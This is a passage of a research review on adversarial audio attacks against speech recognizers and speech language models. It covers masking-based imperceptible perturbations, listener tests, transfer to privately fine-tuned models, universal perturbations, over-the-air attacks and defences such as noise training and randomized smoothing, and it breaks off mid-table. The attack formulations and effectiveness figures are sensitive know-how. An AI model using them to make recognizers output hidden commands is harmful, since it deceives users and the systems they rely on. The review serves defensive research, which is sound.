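To a listener, "similar loudness" can mean that two noises are equally easy to hear or that they interfere equally with understanding the words. An equal signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) guarantees neither. An attacker who wants to stay hidden cares about how easily the noise is heard, but the comparison with ordinary noise depends mostly on how much it interferes with understanding.

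### Auditory masking

Through auditory masking, a loud sound can make a quieter one inaudible, especially if the two are close in frequency. *Disappeared Command* (2022) describes a similar effect in time, where a loud sound hides quieter ones just before and after it. MP3 compression, which *Imperio* (2019) calls the best-known application of masking, saves space by discarding detail that people would not hear. An attacker can put a perturbation where that detail would be.

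Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, used masking in place of a plain size limit. They cut each recording into overlapping windows of 128 milliseconds and calculated the level at each frequency. A peak counts as a masker if it is loud enough to hear in silence and is the strongest sound in its immediate neighbourhood. Each masker hides sounds below a certain level, which falls off on both sides of its frequency. Combining these levels with the quietest sound people can hear in silence gives a masking threshold for every window and frequency. The attack then minimizes

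loss for the target sentence + α × average of max(perturbation level − masking threshold, 0)

If the threshold at some frequency is 50 dB, a perturbation at 47 dB adds nothing to the sum being averaged, and one at 53 dB adds 3. Minimizing this directly was difficult, so Qin and colleagues first found a small perturbation with an ordinary cap, as Carlini and Wagner had done, then removed the cap and added the penalty. They raised α while the recognizer kept producing the target sentence and lowered it when the attack failed.

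An attack may fail if its perturbation must stay fully masked. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* tested this on Kaldi, a recognizer with an older design built from separate parts. When the perturbation was held to the hearing thresholds, the word error rate (WER) against the attacker's sentence was 138% after 500 steps. Letting the perturbation exceed the thresholds by 20 dB lowered the WER to 36%, and ignoring the thresholds lowered it to 2%. Noise described as psychoacoustically hidden may therefore be well above the level that masking can hide.

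### What listeners noticed

Qin and colleagues tested their perturbations on 80 people recruited online, each of whom did 20 tasks in one of three experiments. They asked everyone to wear headphones, allowed replays and excluded three people who failed obvious check questions. They used recordings from LibriSpeech and attacked Lingvo, a recognizer with an attention decoder. For comparison, they also attacked it with Carlini and Wagner's method, using the same target sentences.

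| Question | Clean recording | Masked perturbation | Carlini and Wagner's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this recording contain any noise? (share answering yes) | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| Which of two recordings is more natural? (share choosing the original) | – | 66% | 82% |
| Are these two recordings identical? (share answering yes) | 85% | 76% | 24% |

The first question is closest to a real attack, since a victim would rarely have the original for comparison. The difference between 19% and 23% is not statistically significant, but the test was too small to rule out a modest effect. If the tasks were split evenly, there were about 170 judgements for each kind of recording, and the true difference could be as large as 13 percentage points.

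Listeners could sometimes hear the masked perturbations in a direct comparison. In the second experiment, guessing would give a score of 50%. If some listeners heard the difference and the rest guessed, the 66% score for masked perturbations means about a third heard it, compared with nearly two thirds for Carlini and Wagner's method.

Listeners' answers also depended on what else they had heard. In another round, Qin and colleagues used perturbations designed to survive room echo, which have to be louder. Listeners reported noise in 83% of the perturbed recordings, even with masking, but in only 6% of the clean ones, down from 19%. Qin and colleagues think the obviously noisy examples made clean audio easier to recognize.

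*An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi, 2023) reports much less success with a more detailed masking model, which treats tones and noise-like sounds as different kinds of masker. The 25 listeners, recruited from colleagues and friends, judged 82% of the originals to be clean, but only 36% of the masked examples and 14% of those made with Carlini and Wagner's method. The difference may come from the recognizer, which had recurrent layers and an attention decoder. Other teams also needed fairly loud noise to make such recognizers output a chosen sentence, and masking can't hide all of the noise if an attack needs that much.

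A stricter limit worked better in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025). Because people had detected earlier masked perturbations, Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues lowered every masking threshold by 12 dB. They also added masking in time. Fifteen audio researchers then tried to tell attacked recordings from the originals and were right 59% of the time, not significantly above the 50% expected from guessing. But this attack only had to make the output of speech denoising programs unintelligible, which may require less noise than making a recognizer write a chosen sentence. The recordings also had echo and some background noise, which may have helped to hide the perturbation.

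### Rules of thumb in decibels

Researchers who study attacks often treat noise at an SNR of about 20 dB as tolerable and noise at 30 to 40 dB as hard to hear. The evidence for these figures is weak. Carlini and Wagner said their perturbations were imperceptible if small enough and invited readers to listen for themselves. But in Qin's first experiment, listeners reported noise in two thirds of their answers about audio made with the same method for another recognizer. Caps on the perturbation's sample values are no better established. *WaveGuard* describes perturbations at one cap as fairly perceptible, yet that cap is only a quarter higher than the largest one used in attacks intended to be imperceptible.

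*Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (Zhang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the 20 dB rule, in a small study. The researchers played four attacked recordings, from a set with an average SNR of 17.6 dB, to 20 people, who rated the sound quality 3.01 on average on a scale from 0 to 5. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the noise is acceptable because earlier research set the minimum acceptable score at 3, but the 95% interval runs from 2.73 to 3.29, so the true average could be above or below that score. They compare the noise to that of a café or street and do not claim that it is imperceptible.

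The SNR at which noise becomes audible depends on the playback conditions. Suppose a person plays speech at 65 dB in a room with 30 dB of background noise, and all the sounds have similar spectra. A perturbation at an SNR of 20 dB reaches the ear at 45 dB, well above the background. At an SNR of 40 dB, it reaches the ear at 25 dB, and the background noise probably masks it. Headphones that cut the room noise by 20 dB would leave the same perturbation 15 dB above the background.

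Online studies control neither the equipment nor the participants' hearing. *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (2021) therefore argues that claims of imperceptibility need to be tested in a soundproof chamber with controlled headphones. The study of attacks on Kaldi used both. Its listeners usually rated the original above the masked versions when they could compare them directly, but they rated the masked versions above the unmasked ones.

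### People and recognizers in ordinary noise

For *Too Good to Be True*, 20 people transcribed recordings averaging 11 seconds, some clean and some with noise at −2.5 to 10 dB. They could pause and replay the recordings. The figures below are word error rates, capped at 100% for each recording.

| Listener or recognizer | Clean | Noisy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.9% | 14.4% |
| Parakeet TDT | 3.0% | 5.0% |
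| Whisper large-v3 turbo | 1.9% | 5.9% |
| Whisper base | 2.6% | 14.6% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 3.9% | 29.8% |
| QuartzNet | 5.4% | 41.8% |

On clean speech, the listeners and the recognizers are all within four points of each other. In noise, Parakeet makes about a third as many errors as the listeners, and wav2vec 2.0 makes twice as many as the listeners. The study used only 30 different recordings. Its participants came from diverse backgrounds, so a panel of native speakers might have done better.

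*Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines* (Patman and Chodroff, 2024) compared native British listeners with Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 in pub noise and in steady noise with the spectrum of speech. According to the University of Zurich's summary, *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions*, Whisper large-v3 beat the listeners in steady noise but only matched them in pub noise.

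People and recognizers also failed differently. The listeners tended to write down fragments of a sentence they had only partly heard. Whisper more often produced a grammatical sentence with wrong words in the gaps, and wav2vec 2.0 often produced gibberish in the hardest conditions. *Automatic recognition of second language speech in noise* (2024) reports a similar difference for second-language speakers. Of four recognizers, only Whisper was at least as accurate as people, but its answers differed substantially from theirs, especially in loud noise.

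Hearing tests give a less favourable picture of recognizers. Audiologists often measure the speech reception threshold, the SNR at which a listener gets half the words right. Hoffner, Weihe and colleagues (2025) measured it for Whisper in *Hearing deficits of transformer-based ASR for anechoic and spatial signals*. On unpredictable American English sentences without echo, the largest model did about as well as a person with mild hearing loss. Its threshold was 4.9 dB worse in German, and in rooms with echo it was at least 5.9 dB worse than people's. Stanford Medicine's *Fitzgerald Compares Human and Machine Speech Recognition in Noise* similarly places modern recognizers between normal hearing and mild impairment.

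In the most recent comparison, *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum*, Aldholmi (2026) mixed 40 Arabic sentences with the noise of passengers boarding an aircraft and let people replay each one as often as they liked. The hearing-impaired group took off their hearing aids. TurboScribe is a commercial transcription service.

| Listener or recognizer | 10 dB | 5 dB | −5 dB | −10 dB |
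|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind listeners | 2% | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| Sighted listeners with normal hearing | 5% | 12% | 25% | 40% |
| Whisper | 6% | 15% | 30% | 45% |
| TurboScribe | 8% | 18% | 35% | 50% |
| Hearing-impaired listeners | 20% | 35% | 55% | 75% |

These error rates may be too high. Half the sentences were commands and half were questions, and at −10 dB Aldholmi gives Whisper a WER of 25% for commands and 20% for questions. The overall WER should then be about 22.5%, but the table lists the sum, 45%. The overall figures for the other groups are also sums, except for sighted listeners with normal hearing. Their separate rates are 32% and 18%, which average 25% and would put them slightly behind Whisper instead of ahead of it. The study is therefore stronger evidence that noise hampers both people and recognizers than it is that one copes better than the other.

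### Noise that defeats only the recognizer

Ordinary noise loud enough to make a good recognizer fail usually makes speech harder for people to understand too, because it masks the words. Adversarial noise can make the recognizer fail while people still understand the words. The best direct evidence comes from the Kaldi study, in which 22 people transcribed original recordings and attacked versions with an SNR of roughly 18 to 22 dB. Their WER was 12.59% on the originals and 12.61% on the attacked versions, even though Kaldi transcribed every attacked version as the attacker's sentence. The listeners made errors on the originals because they were not native speakers and the texts were difficult.

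People rarely hear the attacker's phrase either. In *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018), some of the 25 listeners for each example noticed something abnormal, but none made out the phrase. For five of the six examples, only one or two listeners picked the right phrase even when the researchers gave them a choice of phrases.

This contrast can hold even when the attack is audible. Zhang and colleagues tested clearly audible perturbations on seven recognizers that they had not used to compute the attack. The average WER was about 60%, compared with 5% for slightly louder Gaussian noise. Listeners rated how well the spoken content came through at 4.32 out of 5. That rating probably overstates how much they understood, because they also had the original recording and its text. A transcription test without either would be more convincing.

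Almost anyone would hear the noise at 10 dB. At that level, Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues' attack on the encoder's vectors raised wav2vec 2.0's WER by 90 points, while babble raised it by 11. Listeners in *Too Good to Be True* got about 86% of the words right with recorded noise at 10 dB or louder. They would probably have understood most of the attacked speech too, unless the perturbation masked speech unusually well.

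The contrast weakens when the perturbation is about as strong as the speech, because people also find the speech harder to understand. Zhang and colleagues also tested an older attack, AudioShield, whose altered recordings had an SNR of −2.4 dB. Listeners rated the content of these recordings at only 3.32, and the same seven recognizers had an average WER of 53%.

Some recognizers outperform people in steady noise, and noise loud enough to make them fail would already have made most listeners fail. But weaker recognizers can make far more errors than people even without an attacker. In the noisy recordings of *Too Good to Be True*, QuartzNet got 42% of the words wrong, while people got 14% wrong. Whisper can also invent text during long stretches without speech, which people are unlikely to do. A wrong transcript of a recording in which a person hears every word therefore does not prove an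 attack.

The gap between people and Whisper is much larger when Whisper is under attack. In Hoffner and colleagues' rooms with echo, people could tolerate about 6 dB more noise than Whisper. Under attack, the largest Whisper model got about a third of the words wrong at an SNR of 40 dB. For people to miss that many, ordinary noise would probably have to be at least as strong as the speech (an SNR of 0 dB or lower), which makes the gap about 40 dB.

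## Tests on other recognizers, other recordings and through the air

The gap of about 40 dB between people and Whisper holds when the attacker computes the perturbation for that specific network and recording and delivers the result as an unaltered audio file. Ordinary noise degrades recognition without such tailoring. Tests that change the recognizer, the recording or how the sound reaches the recognizer show how much of an attack's advantage depends on it.

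### Recognizers with and without a common ancestor

First-order theory doesn't determine how much a perturbation computed on one recognizer will harm another. Olivier and Raj measured this in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, using untargeted PGD at 25 dB and Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack. The last column compares the output with the attacker's sentence, so lower figures mean a more successful attack.

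| Computed on | Tested on | WER, untargeted | WER against the attacker's sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, CTC | LSTM, attention (same encoder) | 121% | 86% |
| Transformer, CTC | LSTM, attention | 14% | 96% |
| LSTM, CTC | Transformer, attention | 34% | 108% |
| wav2vec 2.0, 960 hours | wav2vec 2.0, 100 hours | 80% | 48% |
| wav2vec 2.0, 100 hours | wav2vec 2.0, 960 hours | 84% | 61% |
| wav2vec 2.0, 960 hours | wav2vec 2.0, large | 46% | 91% |
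| wav2vec 2.0, large | wav2vec 2.0, 960 hours | 37% | 63% |

Targeted attacks, which try to make a recognizer output the attacker's chosen sentence, almost completely failed to transfer between the LSTM and Transformer recognizers, while untargeted attacks did only part of their usual damage. When the recognizers had a common encoder, untargeted attacks transferred fully, but targeted attacks still failed. Olivier and Raj also cite earlier work in which targeted perturbations failed to transfer between DeepSpeech 2 models that differed only in their random training seed.

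The wav2vec 2.0 recognizers behaved differently. The two smaller ones were built from the same pretrained encoder, and a perturbation computed on one made the other transcribe roughly half of the attacker's words. The large version differs in size and starting weights, but perturbations computed on it also transferred part of the sentence. Some of the transfer must therefore come from the shared architecture or pretraining method.

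Most of the transfer seems to come from the shared weights, though. When Olivier and Raj attacked only the vectors of the pretrained encoder, perturbations at 30 dB raised the WERs of the two recognizers built on that encoder to 29% and 49%. The large wav2vec 2.0 stayed at 3.4%, and the four unrelated recognizers between 4% and 8%, close to their levels on clean speech.

Attacks can transfer between recognizers without self-supervised pretraining, which Olivier and Raj suspected was a condition for transfer. *TransferBreaker* shows this with Whisper, which learned from transcribed speech. The paper considers an organization that fine-tunes a public recognizer on its own recordings and keeps the result private. The attacker has only the public version and never queries the private one. The team tested two Whisper models, a multilingual wav2vec 2.0 and MMS in Polish, Portuguese and Arabic,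 fine-tuning each on about 30 hours of speech.

Perturbations computed on the public versions, at an SNR of 27 dB or more, raised the average WER of the fine-tuned versions from 16.4% to 92.6%. The lowest of the twelve WERs was 68.4%, for Whisper large-v3 turbo in Polish. For three of the Polish recognizers, the paper also gives results in ordinary babble at an SNR of 15 dB, which had about 16 times the power of the perturbations.

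| Fine-tuned Polish recognizer | Clean | Babble, 15 dB | Perturbation from the public version, 27 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper medium | 9.6% | 12.9% | 86.7% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 12.2% | 22.6% | 86.2% |
| MMS | 8.9% | 15.6% | 84.0% |

The team fine-tuned Whisper medium and wav2vec 2.0 on up to 1,000 hours of speeches from the Polish parliament. Accuracy on clean speech kept improving with more data, but between 30 and 1,000 hours the WER under attack fell by only 4 to 5 points, to about 82%.

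The paper describes these attacks as nearly as strong as white-box attacks. The closest available comparison is with the public versions themselves, on which the same perturbations produced an average WER of 136%. Fine-tuning therefore appears to weaken the attack somewhat, though a transcript with a WER of 93% is still useless.

The team also tested copies that it had trained to resist attacks. On one of these, a Polish Whisper medium, the WER was 57.5% with a perturbation computed on the network itself, 48.6% with one computed on a twin trained on the same data with a different random seed, and 24.2% with one computed on the public version. An attack computed on a close copy can therefore be nearly as effective as one computed on the network itself, at least when the attacker doesn't need a specific wrong transcript.

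Attacks with a narrower goal transfer less well. In *Never Stop Speaking*, Cheng, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tried to make three speech language models, which answer spoken questions with speech, talk until they reached their length limit. The perturbations succeeded in 81% to 87% of cases on the model used to compute them, but in only 7% to 13% on the other two.

### Attacking several networks at once

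An attacker who doesn't know which model a recognizer was built from can attack several public networks at once, hoping that noise that misleads all of them will mislead others too. Zhang and colleagues did this with a speech tokenizer, a front end that turns sound into units a language model can process. Their attack pushes the tokenizer's features away from their values for clean audio, along with those of HuBERT, Whisper's encoder and an older hand-designed summary of the spectrum.

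They tested nine recognizers, including three commercial services. For a single English speaker, they report an average WER of 61.3%, but this includes HuBERT and Whisper, which they had used to compute the perturbations. The other seven average 40.6%, compared with 3.6% in slightly louder Gaussian noise. On Chinese speech, the other seven average 42.5% under attack and 4.1% in Gaussian noise. The recognizers differ widely, with Chinese results ranging from 6.3% for the commercial service Doubao to 145% for Microsoft's VibeVoice-ASR.

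Transfer between unrelated recognizers seems more common in 2026 than the 2022 results suggested, but the 2026 perturbations were also louder. They had an SNR of 16 to 18 dB, whereas *TransferBreaker* used 27 dB on related, fine-tuned recognizers.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the cause in the gradients of the networks they attacked and found that these gradients partly point in a common direction. HuBERT's WER was 192% under the full attack, 155% when the perturbation was confined to the single most widely shared direction, and 26% when the shared directions were removed from it. HuBERT is one of the attacked networks, so this result does not show that the seven other recognizers have the same weakness.

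Another of their tests comes close to the control that was missing from the comparisons with ordinary noise. They took a finished perturbation and shifted it in time relative to the speech, which leaves its energy and its overall spectrum unchanged. HuBERT's WER was 193% with the perturbation in its proper place, 14% with the shifted copy and 10% with Gaussian noise of the same energy. Nearly all the damage therefore depended on how the perturbation lined up with the speech. (The shift also changes which sounds the perturbation covers, but masking alone could hardly account for so large a difference.)

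### One perturbation for any recording

A perturbation that has to line up so precisely with one recording should have little effect on another. Lu and colleagues tested this on LAS, the recognizer with an attention decoder. They computed a perturbation for each of five training recordings to make LAS output nothing. When they added these perturbations to other recordings, the attack succeeded on an average of 0.7% of the test-clean recordings and 2.7% of the test-other recordings.

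A universal perturbation is one that the attacker designs from the start to work on many recordings. In an untargeted attack, the goal changes from raising the loss for one recording to

maximize the sum over recordings of L(x + δ, y), with no sample of δ larger than c

To first order, the best δ now follows the sum of the gradients for all the recordings in the attacker's collection. If those gradients pointed in unrelated directions, they would largely cancel, and δ would affect a recording outside the collection no more than random noise does. So a universal perturbation can work on new speech only if the recognizer has the same weaknesses on many recordings.

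Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, found that a single perturbation could make DeepSpeech mistranscribe many different recordings. They computed a nine-second perturbation from 5,000 recordings and tested it on others. They counted an attack as successful if the number of character edits needed to turn the new transcript back into the original was more than half the number of characters in the original.

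| Cap on each sample (16-bit scale) | Peak relative to speech | Success on DeepSpeech | Success on a WaveNet recognizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | −38 dB | 72% | 27% |
| 200 | −36 dB | 80% | 31% |
| 300 | −32 dB | 89% | 42% |
| 400 | −30 dB | 88% | 63% |

Random noise with the same amplitude cap succeeded far less often on DeepSpeech. The decibel figures are ratios of peak amplitudes, so −32 dB may correspond to an SNR of only 18 dB if speech peaks at five times its typical amplitude and the perturbation stays near its cap.

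The last column shows transfer to new recordings and a new network at the same time. The perturbation still worked fairly often, but Neekhara and colleagues compared it with random noise only on DeepSpeech, so some of the WaveNet recognizer's errors may reflect a low tolerance for noise of any kind.

Newer recognizers are also vulnerable, as the universal attack on Whisper's language detection at almost 40 dB showed. In *DUAP*, Sun, Jin and colleagues (2026) used 500 recordings to compute a single perturbation on Whisper small, intended to disrupt both speech recognition and speaker identification. By a criterion similar to Neekhara's, it succeeded on every test recording with Whisper and DeepSpeech 2, on 84% with the commercial services of Tencent and Alibaba, and on 60% with iFlytek's.

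The attack achieved this at an SNR of −7 dB, where the perturbation has five times the power of the speech. Sun and colleagues use masking and describe the result as imperceptible, but a program that estimates sound quality rated it 1.63 on a scale from 1 to 5. Ordinary noise at −7 dB would also cause many errors, since white noise at 0 dB already makes Whisper small get about half the words wrong.

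An older universal attack that was 3 dB louder succeeded on only 18% to 54% of recordings with the three commercial services, so loudness does not fully explain the newer attack's success. But Sun and colleagues provide no evidence that a quiet universal perturbation can defeat services the attacker has never examined.

### LAS, RNN-T and CTC with the same encoder

The decoder also affects how easily one perturbation can control the transcript of any recording. Lu and colleagues used the same small Conformer encoder design for all three recognizers and computed targeted universal perturbations four seconds long. They either mixed the perturbation into the start of the speech or placed it before the speech, and they did not try to make it inaudible. The first four rows show how often the output exactly matched the attacker's target on test-clean, and the last row shows the WER under an untargeted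 universal attack.

| Attack | LAS | RNN-T | CTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty transcript, added to the speech | 99.4% | 14.7% | 3.3% |
| "Thank you", added to the speech | 98.7% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Empty transcript, placed before the speech | 99.5% | 41.2% | 1.3% |
| "Thank you", placed before the speech | 99.9% | 35.7% | 0.0% |
| WER, untargeted | 76.0% | 87.5% | 106.1% |

CTC resists the targeted attacks best and has the highest error rate under the untargeted one.

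LAS is easy to control because its decoder determines which parts of the recording to use and when to stop. Lu and colleagues plot an example in which the perturbation drew the decoder's attention to the first few seconds. The decoder output the attacker's text and then the end marker, so it didn't transcribe the rest of the speech. When the perturbation was placed before the speech, a peak 31 dB below that of the speech was enough to produce an empty transcript.

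RNN-T and CTC recognizers must process every encoder vector, so speech that continues after the perturbation can still produce text. When the perturbation was overlaid on the speech, RNN-T's rate of empty transcripts fell sharply for recordings longer than four seconds. When the perturbation was placed before the speech, the rate was about the same for all lengths.

Lu and colleagues suggest that a perturbation placed before the speech leaves the RNN-T decoder in a bad internal state. This explanation needs some qualification for the empty transcript, because the prediction network changes its state only when the recognizer writes something, so it is still in its starting state when the speech begins. The perturbation must first act through the encoder, where self-attention connects it to all the later speech. The decoder may then get stuck because it has rarely been in the middle of a sentence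 with nothing written.

A CTC output layer has no such memory, so a sound placed before the recording can affect later words only through the encoder. Four seconds of silence before each recording had a similar pattern of effects, raising the WER of LAS from 4.9% to 11.9% and that of RNN-T from 2.6% to 4.5%, but leaving CTC at 3.6%.

The same independence can explain CTC's high WER under the untargeted attack, which Lu and colleagues do not explain. To produce an empty transcript, the attacker has to make CTC choose a blank at every vector, and one stray fragment counts as a failure, whereas in an untargeted attack stray fragments help the attacker by raising the WER. Four seconds of sound give about 100 vectors if the encoder keeps one every 40 milliseconds, and a test-clean recording contains 20 words on average. If 25 of those vectors each produce a short wrong word, there are already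 more errors than spoken words. The decoders of LAS and RNN-T take into account what they have already written, which may suppress some of these fragments. LAS can also stop early, which limits its WER to 100%.

CTC's resistance to targeted universal attacks therefore does not make it safer in general. The comparison of the two Parakeet recognizers also suggests this.

The perturbations were also loud, so these results are limited evidence about quiet attacks. Those added to RNN-T and CTC input had peaks twice as high as those of the speech. Lu and colleagues did not test ordinary noise at that level. When they placed the perturbation before the speech and kept its peak 18 dB below that of the speech, RNN-T's rate of empty transcripts dropped from 41% to 3%.

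The attack also succeeded less often with longer targets. A perturbation placed before the speech made LAS transcribe 67% of recordings as "to be or not to be". Adding "that is the question" to the target reduced this to 1.6%, and a target of about thirty words never worked.

### Added noise, compression and loudspeakers

A perturbation can also fail on the recognizer and recording it was made for if the sound changes before it reaches the recognizer. For example, the perturbations in *Audio Adversarial Examples* had to be about 3 times as large (10 dB) to work despite weak random noise, and about 6 times as large (15 dB) to work despite MP3 compression.

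Surprisingly, the perturbation had to be three times as strong to survive added noise. The noise peaked 30 dB below the speech, close to the 31 dB average for the original perturbations. If the boundaries between transcriptions were flat around the perturbed recording, noise of that size would hardly matter, because in five seconds of audio, random noise typically moves the recording towards any one boundary by only 1/283 of the noise's magnitude. Strengthening the perturbation by a few per cent should then have been enough. The much larger increase suggests that the recognizer outputs the target sentence only within a narrow, strongly curved region.

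MP3 compression makes attacks harder because it discards the inaudible detail where an attacker would like to hide the perturbation.

Cheng and colleagues (2026) found a similar result for speech language models. Their attack still worked with a little added random noise, but its success rate fell once the noise was about as large as the perturbation. MP3 compression also weakened the attack. The perturbation was extremely quiet, changing each sample by at most 0.0001 on a scale from −1 to 1. For speech with a typical amplitude of 0.06, the SNR is at least 55 dB.

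Ordinary background noise is much stronger than such a perturbation. If a loudspeaker plays speech at 65 dB in a room with 30 dB of background noise, the noise is about 20 dB stronger than the perturbation. Cheng and colleagues tested only audio files, and their attack would probably fail when played through a loudspeaker.

A recording played through the air picks up room echo and distortion from the loudspeaker and microphone, as well as background noise. Carlini and Wagner's perturbations stopped working when they played them this way. The perturbations in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* did work, because they were computed to withstand many different rooms. The paper tested three short phrases hidden in two clips of music, played to DeepSpeech from half a metre away and also over FM radio. For each of the six combinations of phrase and clip, it found a version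 that produced the phrase every time.

These perturbations were loud. The music-to-perturbation ratio ranged from 13.4 dB down to 0.2 dB, where the perturbation is almost as strong as the music. The phrase "OK Google" needed the most noise in both clips. Qin and colleagues also had to make their masked perturbations louder to withstand room echo.

The 100% success rate is also less certain than it looks. For each combination, the team played 500 intermediate versions ten times over the loudspeaker and ten times over the radio, then reported the quietest one that never failed. A version that works 80% of the time has about a 1% chance of passing all 20 trials, so some of the 500 could have passed by luck. New recordings of the chosen versions would have shown whether this happened. The team says it tested few phrases because each combination took more than 18 hours in a quiet room.

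These results are all for attacks that aim to produce a particular output, so one wrong letter can count as failure. Causing errors of any kind is easier, and adversarial noise degraded Qwen2-Audio's output even when the noise was played through a loudspeaker.

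## Experiments with training, filtering and detection

Room echo and compression can weaken an attack, and a defender can deliberately try to do the same by training the recognizer on difficult audio, changing each recording before recognition, or rejecting recordings that look manipulated. Engineers already use most of these methods against ordinary noise, so experiments with them directly test whether protection against one kind of noise also protects against the other.

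The results depend on what the attacker knows. In an adaptive attack, the attacker takes the defence into account, for example by computing gradients through a filter as well as through the recognizer. A defence tested only against attackers who ignore it may look much stronger than it is.

### Training on noise

Pizzi and colleagues trained each of four recognizers in three ways and attacked the twelve resulting networks. One recognizer was a wav2vec 2.0 with a CTC output and another was a Transformer. The other two had recurrent layers and an attention decoder, and differed only in their set of word fragments and their language model. The first kind of training used 100 hours of LibriSpeech as recorded. The second also used recordings played 5% faster or slower. The third kept the speed changes and added background noise from MUSAN, plus echo in a tenth of the files.

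They then ran 300 targeted attacks on each network with Carlini and Wagner's method, allowing up to 3,000 steps. The attacker had full access to each trained network, so no defence was hidden. A lower segmental SNR in the last column means the attacker needed more noise.

| Recognizer | Changes to the training audio | WER in ordinary noise | Attack success | Segmental SNR of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
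| wav2vec 2.0 | None | 5.4% | 100% | 18.5 dB |
| | Speed | 5.1% | 99.6% | 14.1 dB |
| | Speed, noise, echo | 5.1% | 100% | 18.3 dB |
| Attention, 5,000 fragments | None | 19.5% | 88.3% | 9.3 dB |
| | Speed | 20.0% | 86.0% | 9.5 dB |
| | Speed, noise, echo | 11.5% | 74.0% | 6.7 dB |
| Attention, 1,000 fragments | None | 21.1% | 98.3% | 19.4 dB |
| | Speed | 20.0% | 99.6% | 18.8 dB |
| | Speed, noise, echo | 14.4% | 96.0% | 15.9 dB |
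| Transformer | None | 19.9% | 100% | 28.9 dB |
| | Speed | 19.5% | 100% | 27.2 dB |
| | Speed, noise, echo | 18.9% | 100% | 27.6 dB |

Training with noise cut the attacker's success rate from 88% to 74% on one attention recognizer and from 98% to 96% on the other. Attacks on both also needed about 3 dB more noise. The attacker still succeeded every time against wav2vec 2.0 and the Transformer.

Pizzi and colleagues state without qualification in their abstract that noise augmentation improves robustness to attacks, and their conclusion makes this claim for all the recognizers. Elsewhere they report that it slightly lowered the attacks' success rate against the attention recognizers and brought minor improvements for the other two. This more cautious wording fits the data better. When wav2vec 2.0 was trained with speed changes alone, the attacker needed 4.5 dB more noise and twice as many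 steps, but the version also trained on noise and echo lost nearly all of that gain.

The wav2vec 2.0 and Transformer results are a weak test of whether robustness to ordinary noise carries over to adversarial noise, though, because noisy training hardly improved their performance in ordinary noise either. Attacks became somewhat harder on the two recognizers that did improve, which suggests that robustness carries over slightly. Even without noisy training, an attacker needed 10 dB more noise against one attention recognizer than against the other, so the choice of word fragments and language model mattered more than the training.

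Training on white noise seems to help more. Olivier and Raj fine-tuned DeepSpeech 2 on speech with Gaussian noise (standard deviation 0.02), which cut its WER in such noise from 63% to 16%. The original network had a WER of 27% even in noise of half that amplitude, so the training raised its tolerance for white noise by more than 6 dB. Untargeted attacks then needed about 5 dB more noise to do the same damage, and targeted attacks needed 12 dB more. This roughly agrees with the flat-boundary theory, which predicts that robustness to white noise and to adversarial noise improve by the same number of decibels. However, the WER on clean speech rose from 8% to 13%.

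Training with white noise may help against attacks more than training with recorded noise because white noise has power in every direction an attacker could use. The recognizers and attacks in the two studies differ too much to confirm this. In either case, the gain is small compared with the gap of about 40 dB between white noise and an attack. A recognizer can also become more robust to noise without becoming more robust to attacks, as the wav2vec 2.0 models trained on more audio did in Speech Robust Bench.

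Żelasko and colleagues also trained DeepSpeech 2 on Gaussian noise, and how well this worked depends on the attacker's goal. Under a targeted attack, the training raised the WER against the attacker's sentence from 5% to 83%, so the attack largely failed to produce that sentence. But the WER against the words actually spoken was still 97%, which made the transcript useless. Even the protection against the chosen sentence may come from the attack's limits, a cap of 0.01 and about 100 steps. Olivier and Raj set no fixed cap, and their attack produced the target sentence exactly on a network trained on noise.

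### Adding noise at recognition time

Another defence, randomized smoothing, is possible when a recognizer tolerates white noise well. It adds fresh Gaussian noise to every recording before recognition to try to mask small adversarial perturbations. For a classifier, the defender repeats this many times and takes the most common answer.

The method comes with a mathematical guarantee, which Olivier and Raj adapted to speech. Choose a sentence s and a tolerance k, and let p be the probability that the transcript of a noisy copy has a WER below k when compared with s. Now suppose that an attacker adds a perturbation δ before the defender adds the noise. This moves the centre of the noise distribution by |δ|. Among all sets of waveforms with probability p, the one that loses the most probability from such a move has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Its probability after the move is

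Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − |δ| / σ )

where σ is the standard deviation of the added noise and Φ is the normal distribution function. This stays above one half as long as

|δ| < σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

For any perturbation shorter than this limit, the transcript of a noisy copy will still be close to s more often than not. This guarantee holds for every attack within the limit, including ones not yet invented, but s itself may differ from what the person said.

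The limit follows the same formula as Ford and colleagues' distance to a flat boundary, and it is very small for audio. If 99% of noisy copies of a ten-second recording give a transcript close to s, the guarantee covers only perturbations at least 45 dB quieter than the added noise. For speech with a typical amplitude of 0.06 and noise with σ = 0.02, the added noise is at an SNR of 9.5 dB, so the guarantee covers only perturbations at an SNR of about 54 dB or higher. If only one noisy copy in a million failed, the threshold would still be 48 dB. Most of the attacks in the experiments are much louder than that.

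Calculating the guarantee for a real recording is also impractical, because estimating p with confidence takes tens of thousands of runs per sentence. Simple voting fails too, because when Olivier and Raj added noise at 15 dB to a recording 100 times, they typically got 100 different transcripts. They therefore used ROVER, an older program that combines the outputs of several recognizers by lining up the transcripts and picking the most common word at each position. They used 16 noisy copies per recording.

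The attack adapts to the defence by averaging its gradient over 16 random draws of the noise. The table shows WERs for DeepSpeech 2 on 100 recordings, with σ = 0.02 wherever the defence uses noise. The last column gives the SNR at which a targeted attack succeeded at least approximately.

| Defence | No attack | PGD, 35 dB | PGD, 25 dB | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 63% | 100% | 27 dB |
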